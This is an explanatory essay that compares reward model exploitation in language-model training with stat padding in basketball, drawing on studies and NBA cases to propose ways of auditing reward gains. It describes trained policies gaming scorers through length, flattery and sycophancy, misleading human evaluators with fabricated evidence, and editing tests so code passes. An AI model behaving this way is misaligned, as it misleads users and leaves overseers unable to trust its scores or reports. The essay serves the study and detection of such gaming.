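# Detecting Reward Model Exploitation with Methods from the Study of Stat Padding in Sport

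## Stat padding, reward models and how the two compare

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives text a numerical score. Developers train it on human judgements about which of two answers is better, then use its scores to train a language model such as a chatbot. The score only approximates the quality people want, so the language model can learn to raise the score without improving its answers. AI researchers usually call this reward hacking. "Reward model exploitation" is a more exact term when the scorer is itself a learned model.

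Basketball has a similar problem, which fans and commentators call stat padding. Players can raise their points, rebounds and other published statistics without helping the team win. Since the early 2000s, analysts have developed statistical methods for estimating what each player adds to the result. Some of these methods may help an evaluator decide whether a rise in reward reflects better answers.

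### Training a reward model, and training against it

The raw material is a set of comparisons. A person reads a prompt and two responses and marks the better one. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual design: developers take a language model and add a small output layer that turns its internal representation of the prompt and response into a single number, r. They fit that number with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons:

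P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%. The training loss for each pair is −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), which is large when the rejected response has the higher score. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss. McHale and Morton used the same probability formula to forecast tennis matches, according to *Operational Research* (2023), a survey of that discipline.

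The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change its output. A reward of 2.2 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with another reward.

The data also don't record why a person chose one response over the other. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, name authoritative tone and formatting as features that regularly won human approval and that a reward model learns easily. Reward models also match human choices imperfectly. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a reward model for clinical counselling on about 30,000 items, with preferences taken from clinical psychologists' annotations. It matched the human choice on 78.48% of test pairs.

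Developers then use the scores to train the language model, called the policy. The policy writes responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. In the version that Baldo and colleagues ran, the policy wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and training made those that scored above the group's mean more likely and those below it less likely. For tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, developers now mostly replace the reward model with a program that checks the result. Reward models remain useful for open-ended work, which a program can't check.

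The standard objective for this stage is to maximize

E[R(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a prompt, y is a response that the policy π generates, and R(x, y) is the reward model's score. E[R(x, y)] is the average score over many prompts and responses. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of π₀, the model before this stage. Developers estimate it by sampling responses from the current policy and averaging log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x). It grows quickly when the policy often produces text that the starting model almost never would. The constant β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this drift.

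Lambert derives the policy that maximizes this objective. Each response's probability is its starting probability times exp(R(x, y)/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. The exponential turns small errors in the scorer into large changes in behaviour. Suppose 10% of a model's responses end with an offer of further help but are otherwise like the rest, and the offer adds 0.2 to the reward without improving quality. If β is 0.1, the odds of such an ending rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and its share goes from 10% to about 45%.

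A drift penalty limits useful changes as well as useless ones. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, measured both effects on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, using a test of whether a model keeps a correct answer when the user disagrees. The rate of sycophancy, meaning agreement at the expense of accuracy, rose from 34.1% before training on the reward model to 67.6% after training without the penalty, but only to 53.8% with it. Helpfulness rose from 44.8 to 79.2 without the penalty and to 70.1 with it.

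### Box scores, plus-minus and the missing rebound

A box score is the statistical summary of a game. *Modeling Player and Team Performance in Basketball* (Terner and Franks, 2020) lists the entries in a basketball box score, including shots attempted and made, points, assists, rebounds, steals, blocked shots, turnovers, fouls and time on court. An assist is a pass that leads to a basket, and a rebound is a recovery of the ball after a missed shot. Most of the entries are counting statistics, which are tallies of events that are each credited to one player. When a defender's position discourages an opponent from shooting, none of these statistics record it.

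Plus-minus is calculated from the score, not from these events. A player's raw plus-minus is the points the team scored while that player was on the court, minus the points it conceded in that time. A player can do well on one kind of record and badly on the other in the same game. The Basketball Reference page *Milwaukee Bucks at Washington Wizards Box Score, March 13, 2021* (2021) lists Giannis Antetokounmpo with 33 points, 11 rebounds, 11 assists and a plus-minus of +18. His teammate Jrue Holiday has a plus-minus of −5 despite a respectable 18 points and 8 rebounds.

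That figure doesn't establish how good Holiday is, because everyone on the court at a given moment receives the same margin. Terner and Franks point out that a weaker player therefore gains from sharing the floor with a stronger one. Analysts deal with this by running regressions across many different lineups.

Two years later, against the same opponent, Antetokounmpo gave an unusually clear example of stat padding. On 5 March 2023, Milwaukee was about to beat Washington 117–111 when he collected a missed shot with about ten seconds left. That gave him nine rebounds, along with 23 points and 13 assists, so he needed one more rebound for a triple-double, which means reaching ten in three statistical categories. The result was settled and Milwaukee only had to let the clock run out, according to CBS Sports' *Bucks' Giannis Antetokounmpo has triple-double revoked by NBA*. Antetokounmpo instead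 carried the ball to the other end, deliberately threw it against the bottom of the rim and caught it. Statisticians at the arena credited him with a missed shot and a tenth rebound, the Associated Press (2023) reported in *Giannis' triple-double taken away by the NBA in stat review*. Antetokounmpo said afterwards that he "kind of stole one."

The league, which reviews the statistics of every game, removed the rebound the next day. Sports Illustrated's *NBA rescinds Giannis' 10th rebound in game vs. Washington Wizards* (2023) quotes the reason as ESPN's Zach Lowe reported it: a shot counts as an attempt only if the player takes it "with intent to score a field-goal". The correction lowered Antetokounmpo's season average from 11.94 rebounds to 11.92. It also raised his shooting percentage from .538 to .539 because it removed the deliberate miss, so the padding had slightly worsened another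 of his statistics. A reward model returns only one number, so an evaluator who wants to check for a similar effect has to construct other measures.

Intent was easy to establish here because the player more or less admitted it. It was also easy in 2003, when Cleveland's Ricky Davis shot at the wrong basket to get a rebound with six seconds left in a 25-point game. Intent is harder to establish in other cases. Fox Sports' *Giannis loses triple-double amid stat padding talk* describes the earlier suspicion of Russell Westbrook and Nikola Jokić, who both often recorded triple-doubles, and the firm denial from Jokić's coach. Players often know exactly what they need, because teams receive a statistics sheet at every time-out, but knowing the total doesn't show that a player chased it. A rule about intent is therefore little help in such cases. Stat padding is easier to identify if it is defined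 by its effect, as play that improves a player's recorded statistics with little or no benefit to the team.

### Exploiting a scorer and tampering with a test

The same approach suits language models, where intent is even harder to establish. The proxy reward is the reward model's score, and the reference outcome is an independent measure of real quality. Reward model exploitation is raising the proxy reward by means that do not improve the reference outcome. Beigi and colleagues define reward hacking more strictly, as a rise in reward together with a fall in what people would truly prefer. Under the broader definition, a change that raises the reward without improving quality counts even if it does no harm, just as the tenth rebound was padding although it did not hurt Milwaukee.

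Baldo and colleagues recorded reward model exploitation as it developed in their counselling experiment. They trained a policy for 200 steps on the reward model's score alone and checked it against MindEval, a separate benchmark of mental health support conversations. The reward kept rising, but the benchmark score peaked at 3.69 and then fell, averaging 3.39 over the late checkpoints. The share of replies beginning with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. In a parallel run on short stories, nearly every story at the end of training contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt had asked for. A single reply that begins with "Okay" is harmless, so the fault is visible only in how often such replies occur.

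The researchers then added about 15,000 pairs aimed at the behaviours they had found and retrained the reward model. Its accuracy barely changed, to 78.61%. A policy trained against the new version again gained reward, this time mostly through different behaviours, while its benchmark score declined. Lambert distinguishes this failure from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones by the same measure. A policy that exploits a reward model can keep scoring well on new prompts because the measure itself is flawed.

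Some gains during such training are real. When Beigi and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to write summaries, the average length more than doubled, from 142 to 341 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). The summaries' ROUGE-L score, which measures overlap with reference summaries, also improved slightly, from 22.8 to 24.1.

Tampering with how output is scored is a different fault from exploiting a reward model's biases. A model that writes code may be rewarded for passing tests, and if it can edit the tests, it can pass them without solving the problem. Wang and colleagues place the two faults at opposite ends of a four-level classification. Wordiness, flattery and excess politeness belong to the feature level, where a policy amplifies surface traits that go with high scores. Rewritten tests and altered logs belong to the environment level. A long, flattering, confident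 answer leaves the reward model intact and gets the score any such text would get, whereas a rewritten test no longer measures the task. The basketball equivalent of tampering is changing the numbers on the scoresheet.

The distinction affects what an evaluator should look for. A changed test file is direct evidence of tampering. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark that separates reward tampering from sycophancy and style gaming, labels one set of cases mechanically from the files the model produced. To tell whether a compliment at the start of an answer is exploitation, an evaluator must estimate how much compliments add to the score and how much they add to quality. Sports analysts make this kind of estimate, but file comparison and access controls are better tools against tampering.

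Beigi and colleagues study code gaming alongside length and sycophancy. A model they trained only to game code tests became 22.5% more sycophantic, although its training did not reward sycophancy. Code gaming and sycophancy may therefore be connected in training, which is a reason to study them together even though they call for different checks.

### Two mappings between the fields

One comparison, here called the player mapping, treats the policy as the player, the proxy reward as the box score and real quality as winning. An evaluator who sees reward rise after training is like a general manager whose forward has started to average more rebounds. The manager wants to know whether the extra rebounds help the team win more.

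The lineup mapping treats a single response as a lineup and its features as the players on the court together. A response feature is any measurable property of the text, such as its length, an opening compliment or the correctness of its facts. The reward applies to the whole response, as a scoring margin applies to all five players, so an evaluator has to divide it among the features. Dividing the proxy reward estimates how much each feature adds to the score, and dividing the reference outcome in the same way estimates how much each feature adds to quality. A feature that adds a lot to the score but almost nothing to quality is the counterpart of a padded statistic.

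No published study appears to apply sports analytics to the auditing of reward models. The comparison therefore rests on the structure the two problems share, and each method still has to be shown to work on reward models. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe this structure in general terms as optimization breaking down the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. They distinguish several ways this happens, and the differences matter for this comparison.

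In the simplest case, the proxy equals the goal plus random noise. If the goal and the noise are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, items picked for scoring 2 points above average on the proxy will, on average, be only 1 point above average on the goal. The other point is luck. A rookie with one unusually good month fits this case, and nobody would accuse him of padding. In the second case, optimizing the proxy leads to situations where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds, as when a policy drifts towards responses unlike any that human raters compared. In the third, an agent with its own goals acts on the metric, as Antetokounmpo did with his rebound. A policy can end up with inflated scores in any of these ways, some of which require no awareness of the scorer, so the analogy with a scheming player is limited.

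The lineup mapping also has a weakness, because a coach can replace one player and leave the other four on the court, while deleting an unnecessary paragraph may remove a correct fact with it. Basketball has the further advantage of a final score that nobody disputes.

### An invented example

The following case and its numbers are invented. A developer trains a question-answering assistant against a reward model and compares its answers to the same questions before and after training.

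| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Mean length | 200 words | 320 words |
| Responses that open with praise of the user | 10% | 60% |
| Correct answers | 70% | 72% |

Mean reward has risen by 1.2. When two responses to the same question differ in score by that amount, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that a person would choose the higher-scoring one about 77% of the time. If the scores are accurate, this is a large improvement.

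Most of the increase in reward must have come from something other than correctness. Two more correct answers in every hundred would produce a gain of 1.2 only if each were worth 60 points of reward, and a lead of 5 points already implies a preference of more than 99%. The extra length and the praise are the obvious candidates, but the table doesn't establish that they caused the increase. Some of the additional 120 words may hold explanations that users need, and the responses may have become clearer in ways that none of the four rows measures.

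A falling benchmark score exposed the problem with the counselling policy that Baldo and colleagues trained. Here the one direct measure of quality has risen slightly, and a developer hoping for good news could find it in every row except praise. The audit has to establish how much of the 1.2 gain is real.

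## Choosing the outcome that reward is checked against

To decide whether a player's rebounds are padding, an analyst must compare them with another measure of value, and the comparison fails if padding raises that measure too. The Player Efficiency Rating (PER), for example, adds up a player's good box-score entries, subtracts the bad ones and adjusts for playing time. A pointless rebound raises PER just as a useful one does, so PER can't separate them. An evaluator runs the same risk when checking a reward model against a second model trained on the same human judgements. If both give higher scores to flattering answers, the check won't detect the flattery. The reference outcome must be one that the suspected behaviour can't raise without a real improvement.

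### The scoring margin and the chance of winning

Basketball analysts can use the scoring margin as the outcome, since a pointless rebound doesn't change it. But the margin counts all points equally, including those scored after one team has effectively won. In *Estimating an NBA player's impact on his team's chances of winning*, Deshpande and Jensen (2016) instead valued each stretch of play by how much it changed the home team's chance of winning.

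They first estimated that chance for each combination of lead and elapsed time, using games from seven seasons. The raw records were thin in places. A home team had trailed by 18 points after five minutes only once, and it had won, which taken literally would mean that such a team always wins. Deshpande and Jensen therefore pooled situations within three seconds and two points of each other, and added imaginary wins and losses to steady the estimates. They then divided the 2013–14 season into 35,799 shifts, the periods between substitutions when the same ten players are on the court. The value of a shift is

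y = p(end of shift) − p(start of shift)

where p is the home team's estimated chance of winning. A regression then divides these changes among the players.

Suppose the home team's lead drops from 5 points to 0 in the last minute of the first half, and its chance of winning falls from 72% to 56%. If its lead instead drops from 30 to 25 in the last minute of the game, its chance stays at 100%. Plus-minus gives the home players −5 in both cases, but y is −16 percentage points in the first case and zero in the second. A player who was on the court for the first-half drop and for a later 5-point gain in a decided game would have a plus-minus of zero, even though his team's chance of winning fell while he played. Antetokounmpo's tenth rebound, in a game already decided, would add almost nothing to y.

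The method works well in an extreme case. DeAndre Liggins played 84 seconds all season, made his only shot and took one rebound, which gave him a PER of 129.47 against a league average of 15. His team already had a 96.7% chance of winning when he came on, and his estimated effect on winning was close to zero. Brook Lopez and Kyrie Irving had the ninth and twenty-ninth highest PERs but only middling effects on winning. Deshpande and Jensen suggest that the players' coaches may not have used them at the most useful times, so a gap between PER and effect on winning doesn't prove that a player was padding.

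An outcome that is hard to inflate can also be noisy. The correlation between players' win-probability scores in consecutive seasons was 0.242, compared with 0.75 for PER, partly because win-probability scores depend on the situations in which a player appears. The 95% interval for LeBron James's rank on these scores ran from 3rd to 317th among 488 players. PER is more consistent from season to season, but that doesn't make it a better measure of winning.

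Even the margin of victory stops being a neutral measure once a league rewards it. In November 2023, Boston had to beat Chicago by at least 23 points to win its group in a new tournament that used point differential as a tiebreaker. Boston deliberately fouled Andre Drummond while leading by 30 in the fourth quarter, according to CBS Sports' *Celtics use the Hack-A-Drummond strategy to help them advance*. Drummond made one of six free throws. CBS Sports' *Jaylen Brown scores 30 points as Celtics pound Bulls 124-97* (2023) reported that Chicago's coach, Billy Donovan, was upset but blamed the tiebreaker. Boston had a real use for the extra points, so this wasn't stat padding, but it made the final margin of 27 a poorer guide than usual to the difference between the teams.

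An evaluator could weight prompts in the same way, giving more weight to those where a better answer would change what happens to the user. Gains on questions that the old policy already answered well would then count for little. Deshpande and Jensen had seven seasons of games with known winners, but conversations rarely have a recorded result, so the evaluator would have to choose the weights by judgement.

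### What an evaluator can use instead

For some prompts, the evaluator can check whether the answer is correct. *Better Call Reward* (2026) did this with a model trained on legal reasoning. The proxy reward rose during training, but accuracy on 320 held-out examples fell by 43 percentage points. The trained model got 141 examples wrong that the original had got right, and corrected only 4 of the original's errors. As accuracy fell, its answers became longer and contained more citations and legal jargon, which made them look more like a lawyer's work.

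Such checks are hard to pad, but few exist for open-ended work, and they cover only part of what people want from an answer. Mixing checkable questions with ordinary prompts gives strong evidence about accuracy but weak evidence about clarity or tact.

Fresh expert judgement can cover usefulness as well as accuracy, provided that the experts have time to check the answers and don't know which policy wrote them. Their reliability still needs testing. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review of major papers on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), most of which gave no figures for how far their raters agreed. The omission matters because Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. To detect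 inconsistency, an evaluator can have raters judge some answers twice, without telling them, and measure how often they change their minds.

The closest equivalent to winning games is the result a user gets from an answer, such as whether a program ran in the user's project or whether a customer had to ask the same question again. These results arrive late and depend on many things besides the answer. The easiest results to collect, such as star ratings and return visits, mostly measure whether users liked the answer.

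### Gold reward models and overoptimization

The remaining option is a stronger reward model, usually called a gold model, which can score thousands of responses cheaply. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) set the pattern for this kind of study in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they wanted, so they replaced the human raters with a gold model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized against a proxy and scored the resulting responses with the gold model. Within the experiment, they defined true quality as the gold score.

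They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n responses and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. For both they measured the distance from the starting policy as d = √KL, where KL is the divergence used in the drift penalty. Best-of-n has a KL of log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 6 for n = 1,000 and about 10 for n = 60,000. The gold score R, measured from the starting policy's average, followed these curves:

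Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constant α describes the early gain and β describes how fast it erodes. Both depend on the optimization method and the proxy model. The gain peaks where the slope is zero, at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n reaches its highest gold gain of 1 at d = 2, or a KL of 4. By d = 4, or a KL of 16, the gain has fallen to zero. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, then confirmed it with an experiment up to n = 60,000.

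The proxy score kept rising while the gold score fell. A drift penalty didn't improve the gold score at a given KL, and had much the same effect as stopping training early. In a separate account of the mathematics, OpenAI reported that in settings such as summarization, reinforcement learning typically reached a KL of around 10 before the true objective began to decline.

Luck alone also can't explain the downturn. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score would never turn down. A falling gold score suggests a different kind of error, such as the proxy badly misjudging certain responses once the policy learns to produce them.

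Later work has tested the pattern with stronger models. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and asked how the best attainable gain depends on the amount of preference data. Their answer is that it grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL the policy may spend. Once K exceeds roughly log M, further drift brings little benefit and risks overoptimization. Extra data help slowly, since squaring the number of comparisons raises the theoretical ceiling by only about 40%. The formula fitted their experiments closely, although a plain logarithm of M did about equally well for the smallest proxy model.

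Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found the same rise and fall with a different kind of scorer. They trained a policy on medical questions, with a cheap language model judging each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, which cost about 20 times as much, marked the policy's answers to a separate set of questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score for the same answers rose to 72%.

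Yang and colleagues rely on the direction of the two curves rather than the size of the gap between them, because the stronger judge may be biased too. A judge that is always 10 points too harsh can't turn a rising curve into a falling one. As they acknowledge, this argument doesn't cover a judge whose errors change as the policy changes. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a constant error in the proxy is also harmless when selecting responses, because adding a constant to the true reward doesn't change how responses rank.

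A proxy's errors do more damage when they affect the best responses. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compared proxies that were wrong about different parts of the quality range. When a proxy reversed the order of the best responses, results looked acceptable at low KL and collapsed as KL grew. A proxy that ranked only the top 10% correctly came close to the best possible result at moderate KL. An evaluator should therefore test a gold model on the responses with the highest proxy scores, since an average over ordinary responses could hide these errors.

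A gold model may also have the same blind spots as the proxy, for example if it only applies the same criteria more carefully. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that strong judges using the list of training criteria preferred the trained policy to the original, but judges without the list preferred the original. A better training judge reduced the exploitation but couldn't make up for important faults that the list left out.

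### Reward hacking as a broken correlation

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turned this pattern into a formal definition. Let R be the true reward, R̃ the proxy and π_base a base policy, such as the model before training. R̃ counts as a correlated proxy if, over the base policy's behaviour,

corr(R̃, R) = r > 0

Reward hacking then occurs when a policy π optimized for R̃ does worse than the base policy on the true reward:

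J(π, R) < J(π_base, R)

where J is the average reward a policy earns. The correlation requirement excludes proxies that never had anything to do with the goal. In one of their examples, the designers of a traffic simulator want short journeys and reward high average speed, which goes with short journeys when people drive normally. A policy trained on speed makes cars block the motorway's entry ramps. Traffic on the motorway then moves fast, and the cars on the ramps never arrive.

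In their language-model experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues used a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The base policy had a true reward of 16.37. Training on the proxy without a drift penalty lowered this to 9.16, while the best penalized versions reached 16.81 and 16.94. In the other environments, they also trained a policy directly on the true reward to see how well a policy could do. They didn't do this for the language model because enough optimization could exploit the large reward model too. A gold model is a useful reference only while nobody trains against it or repeatedly picks checkpoints by its score.

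The definition sets a demanding threshold. In the invented example, correct answers rose from 70% to 72%, so by that measure the assistant isn't reward hacking, even if praise and extra length produced nearly all of the 1.2 gain in reward. Producing the gain that way would still count as reward model exploitation, and a developer will want to detect a false improvement before results start to decline.

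### When approval rises and correctness doesn't

Human approval seems a natural outcome to check reward against, since the reward model only imitates it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training could raise approval without raising correctness. In one task the policy chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and in the other it wrote a program. People had three minutes to judge whether a passage answer was correct and ten to judge a program, without knowing whether the output came from the policy before or after training. The researchers had answer keys and full sets of program tests, so they could count how often people accepted wrong outputs.

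| Task and training signal | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Passage questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three settings. The evaluators spent at least as long on the trained policy's outputs, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. The trained policy had become better at fabricating plausible evidence, and some of its faulty programs passed every test the evaluators wrote.

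A later review of the code greatly weakens these results as evidence about normal training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that the reward models never saw the passages that the questions were about. The policy saw passages cut so short that about 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. Under those conditions, a policy can learn to give convincing answers but not correct ones. The reviewers gave the policy and the reward model the full passages, switched to a newer language model and made some smaller changes. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward hacking disappeared. They re-ran only the setting with the general reward model and didn't repeat the human study.

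The corrected experiment suggests that a reasonably well-informed reward model can lead to real improvement. It doesn't change the human measurements, which are what matter for choosing a reference outcome. People with limited time accepted many more wrong answers from a policy that had learned to persuade. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar combination in another setting. After RLHF, evaluators gave the top rating to more than 80% of a model's responses, a 48% increase, while misleading language such as weasel words and unverified claims became more common. The ICLR Blogposts review, though critical, accepts that optimizing for users' feedback has created incentives to mislead in real products.

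Human approval can therefore be padded, which exposes the main weakness of the comparison with basketball. A player can inflate his rebounds, or a team its winning margin, without changing who won, but open-ended writing has no such result to check against. Checkable answers cover only a small part of quality, and experts, gold models and user ratings are also proxies that a policy may learn to satisfy. The sports methods can still divide credit or measure the effect of a change, but their conclusions will be no more reliable than the reference outcome the evaluator chooses.

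It helps to combine references that are unlikely to fail in the same way. A confident tone may persuade a hurried expert but won't change the result of a fact check, and an expert can notice that an accurate answer is unreadable, which a fact check will miss. Experts also need the source material and enough time to use it, since the evaluators in the passage experiment had only three minutes for texts of about 5,000 tokens.

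### How many prompts the example needs

The developer in the invented example has one sound reference outcome, the share of correct answers. Suppose the 70% and 72% each come from 1,000 prompts. If the two sets of results are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.70 × 0.30/1,000 + 0.72 × 0.28/1,000) ≈ 0.020

or 2 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 6, so the developer can't tell the improvement from zero. This is a common situation. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing models, warns that a 2-point gap is often within the noise even on a benchmark of a few thousand items.

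With about 4,000 prompts per policy, a measured difference of 2 points would just reach the usual 5% significance level. A true gain of 2 points would still fail the test about half the time, because the measured difference would fall below the true one as often as above it. An 80% chance of detecting the gain takes roughly 8,100 prompts per policy, enough to make the true difference about 2.8 standard errors.

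The developer can manage with fewer because both policies answered the same questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends analysing the difference on each question instead of comparing two averages. Questions that both policies get right, or both get wrong, contribute a difference of zero, so variation in difficulty largely cancels out. If b is the share of questions that are newly correct and c the share that are newly wrong, the standard error is

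√((b + c − (b − c)²)/n)

Suppose b is 8% and c is 6%. The gain is still 2 points, but with 1,000 questions the standard error falls to about 1.2 points. The interval runs from −0.3 to 4.3, which still includes zero. Detecting the gain with 80% probability takes about 2,700 questions, a third of the earlier number. How much pairing reduces the number of questions needed depends on how often the policies agree. If their successes were unrelated, 21.6% of the questions would be newly correct and 19.6% newly wrong, and pairing would not reduce the number at all. For the legal-reasoning model, 320 examples were enough because its accuracy fell so far, with 141 changes for the worse and 4 for the better.

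Averaging several answers to each question reduces the noise further. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that such methods can reveal differences several times smaller. However, repeated answers to the same question aren't independent, and treating them as if they were makes the standard error look too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% below their true size. If the developer's calculation were off by that much, the audit would need roughly three to six times as many questions, assuming that the extra noise averages out in the same way.

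A smaller study can test the reward model's larger prediction. The model scores the new answers about 1.2 higher on most questions, which would imply that people prefer them 77% of the time. If experts compared the old and new answers to 200 questions, their preference rate would have a standard error of about 3 points. If they preferred the new answers only about 55% of the time, most of the predicted improvement would be missing. A result near 77% would be harder to interpret, because praise and length may influence the experts just as they influenced the original raters.

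## Testing the scorer for bias

A player's assist total depends on the scorekeeper as well as on his passing. In 1997 a Vancouver scorekeeper, protesting inaccurate box scores, gave Nick Van Exel of the visiting Los Angeles Lakers 23 assists in one game, several of them absurd. *Adjusting for Scorekeeper Bias in NBA Box Scores* (van Bommel and Bornn, 2016) reports that nobody detected the protest or corrected the box score. An analyst who used that total to judge Van Exel's passing would have been misled by the scorekeeper's decisions.

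A rise in reward can also come from a fault in the scorer, so it makes sense to test the reward model early. The tests require no further training, and the evaluator can use them to find which habits could raise a policy's reward.

### Generosity and bias in scorekeeping

Each home team employs its own scorekeepers, who award an assist when they judge that a pass contributed directly to a basket. Scorekeepers can easily disagree about this. Van Bommel and Bornn distinguished a scorekeeper's generosity, which is how readily they award assists to either team, from their bias, which is how much more readily they award assists to the home team than to the visitors.

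Their first model used box scores from the 2015–16 season to predict the share of a team's baskets that came with an assist:

assist share = baseline + home advantage + team + opponent + generosity + bias

The bias term applies only to the home team. The team and opponent terms account for playing style, since a team that passes a lot will get more assists under any scorekeeper. But if a team passed better at home than away, the bias term would wrongly include that difference.

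To get around this, van Bommel and Bornn examined individual passes. Cameras recorded the positions of the ball and all ten players 25 times a second. The data included 82,493 potential assists, meaning passes to a player who then scored within seven seconds without losing the ball or passing it on. Scorekeepers had credited 65.6% of these as assists. A second model predicted whether the scorekeeper had credited each one, using the teams, the passer, the scorekeeper and details such as how long the shooter held the ball, how often he dribbled and how close the defenders were. It was wrong about 6.6% of new passes. Without the tracking data, the error rate was 34.4%, no better than calling every potential assist an assist.

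Removing only the scorekeeper terms raised the error rate to just 7.0%, so most decisions depend on the play itself. Small differences between scorekeepers still add up over a season. The Utah scorekeeper awarded 9.7 fewer assists a game than the one in Atlanta, according to CFJC Today's *New study suggests NBA scorekeeper bias impacts box scores across the league* (2017). The paper itself gives a gap of 5.76 assists a game between home teams in Utah and New Orleans, the two extremes, when teams averaged about 22. The larger figure may count both teams' assists. Utah's Gordon Hayward lost about 25 assists over the season to his home scorekeeper, while LeBron James gained about 15 from his.

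The generosity estimates were more consistent between seasons than the bias estimates, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.89 compared with 0.46 to 0.63, probably because only the home team's passes help to estimate bias. Some other results are ambiguous. For example, Chris Paul received about 16 more assists than the model predicted from his position, the scorekeepers and the measured features of his passes. Scorekeepers may favour famous passers, or his passes may have been better in ways that the model didn't measure. Similarly, an evaluator who finds that a reward model favours a certain kind of answer will have to consider whether the reward model is biased or those answers are better in ways that the evaluator didn't measure.

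Broader data also suggest a bias towards the home team. The Ringer's *The NBA's Home-Court Assist Advantage Is No More* counted 278 players with at least 2,000 assists since 1983–84, and 256 of them averaged more at home than away. Teams score more at home, which explains only part of the difference. The article also describes a more telling result from the analyst Seth Partnow. When a player shot within half a second of catching the ball, passers got an assist equally often at home and away, but the home passer's advantage grew as the delay lengthened. Scorekeepers who give the home team the benefit of the doubt would produce that pattern, while better passing at home wouldn't obviously do so. Inside Science reported that researchers who analysed 100,000 college basketball games found the largest home advantages in blocks and assists, the most subjective statistics.

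Rebounds leave less room for judgement, but scorekeepers can still pad them. In *Statistical Anomalies Associated with NBA Scorekeepers*, Diemer, Kim and Kneavel tested a former scorekeeper's claim that padding was widespread. They studied each team's top two rebounders from 2000–01 to 2017–18. Temple University's *Are NBA scorekeepers stuffing the box scores?* (2020) gives the sample as 72,399 games, evidently counting each player's games separately. When a player was close to ten rebounds, scorekeepers tended to push him into double digits. The effect appeared only with home scorekeepers, according to Temple University's *Do NBA scorekeepers pad stats?*. Because players can chase round numbers in any arena, a home-only effect is better evidence of scorekeeper bias than an effect found in every arena would be.

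### The Jaren Jackson Jr. allegation

A large gap between home and away figures doesn't prove that a scorekeeper is inflating them. In January 2023 Jaren Jackson Jr. of Memphis was the favourite for the NBA's award for best defensive player. Bleacher Report noted that he was averaging 4.1 blocks a game at home and 2.2 away, and a Reddit user accused the Memphis scorekeeper of fraud. According to NBC Sports, the post spread so widely that some Las Vegas sportsbooks stopped taking bets on the award. Defector found that the user had identified seven doubtful plays after watching highlights of only a few games.

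The league replied that independent auditors review every statistical decision during games, and that all the plays in question had been scored according to its manual, Deseret News reported. Because the league had an interest in defending its scoring, stronger evidence came from a reporter, Kevin O'Connor, who watched all 66 of Jackson's home blocks in slow motion and judged that only three were wrong, according to CBS Sports' *Grizzlies, Jaren Jackson Jr. stat controversy, explained* (2023). Removing those three lowers his home average from about 4.1 blocks a game to 3.9, which leaves nearly the whole gap.

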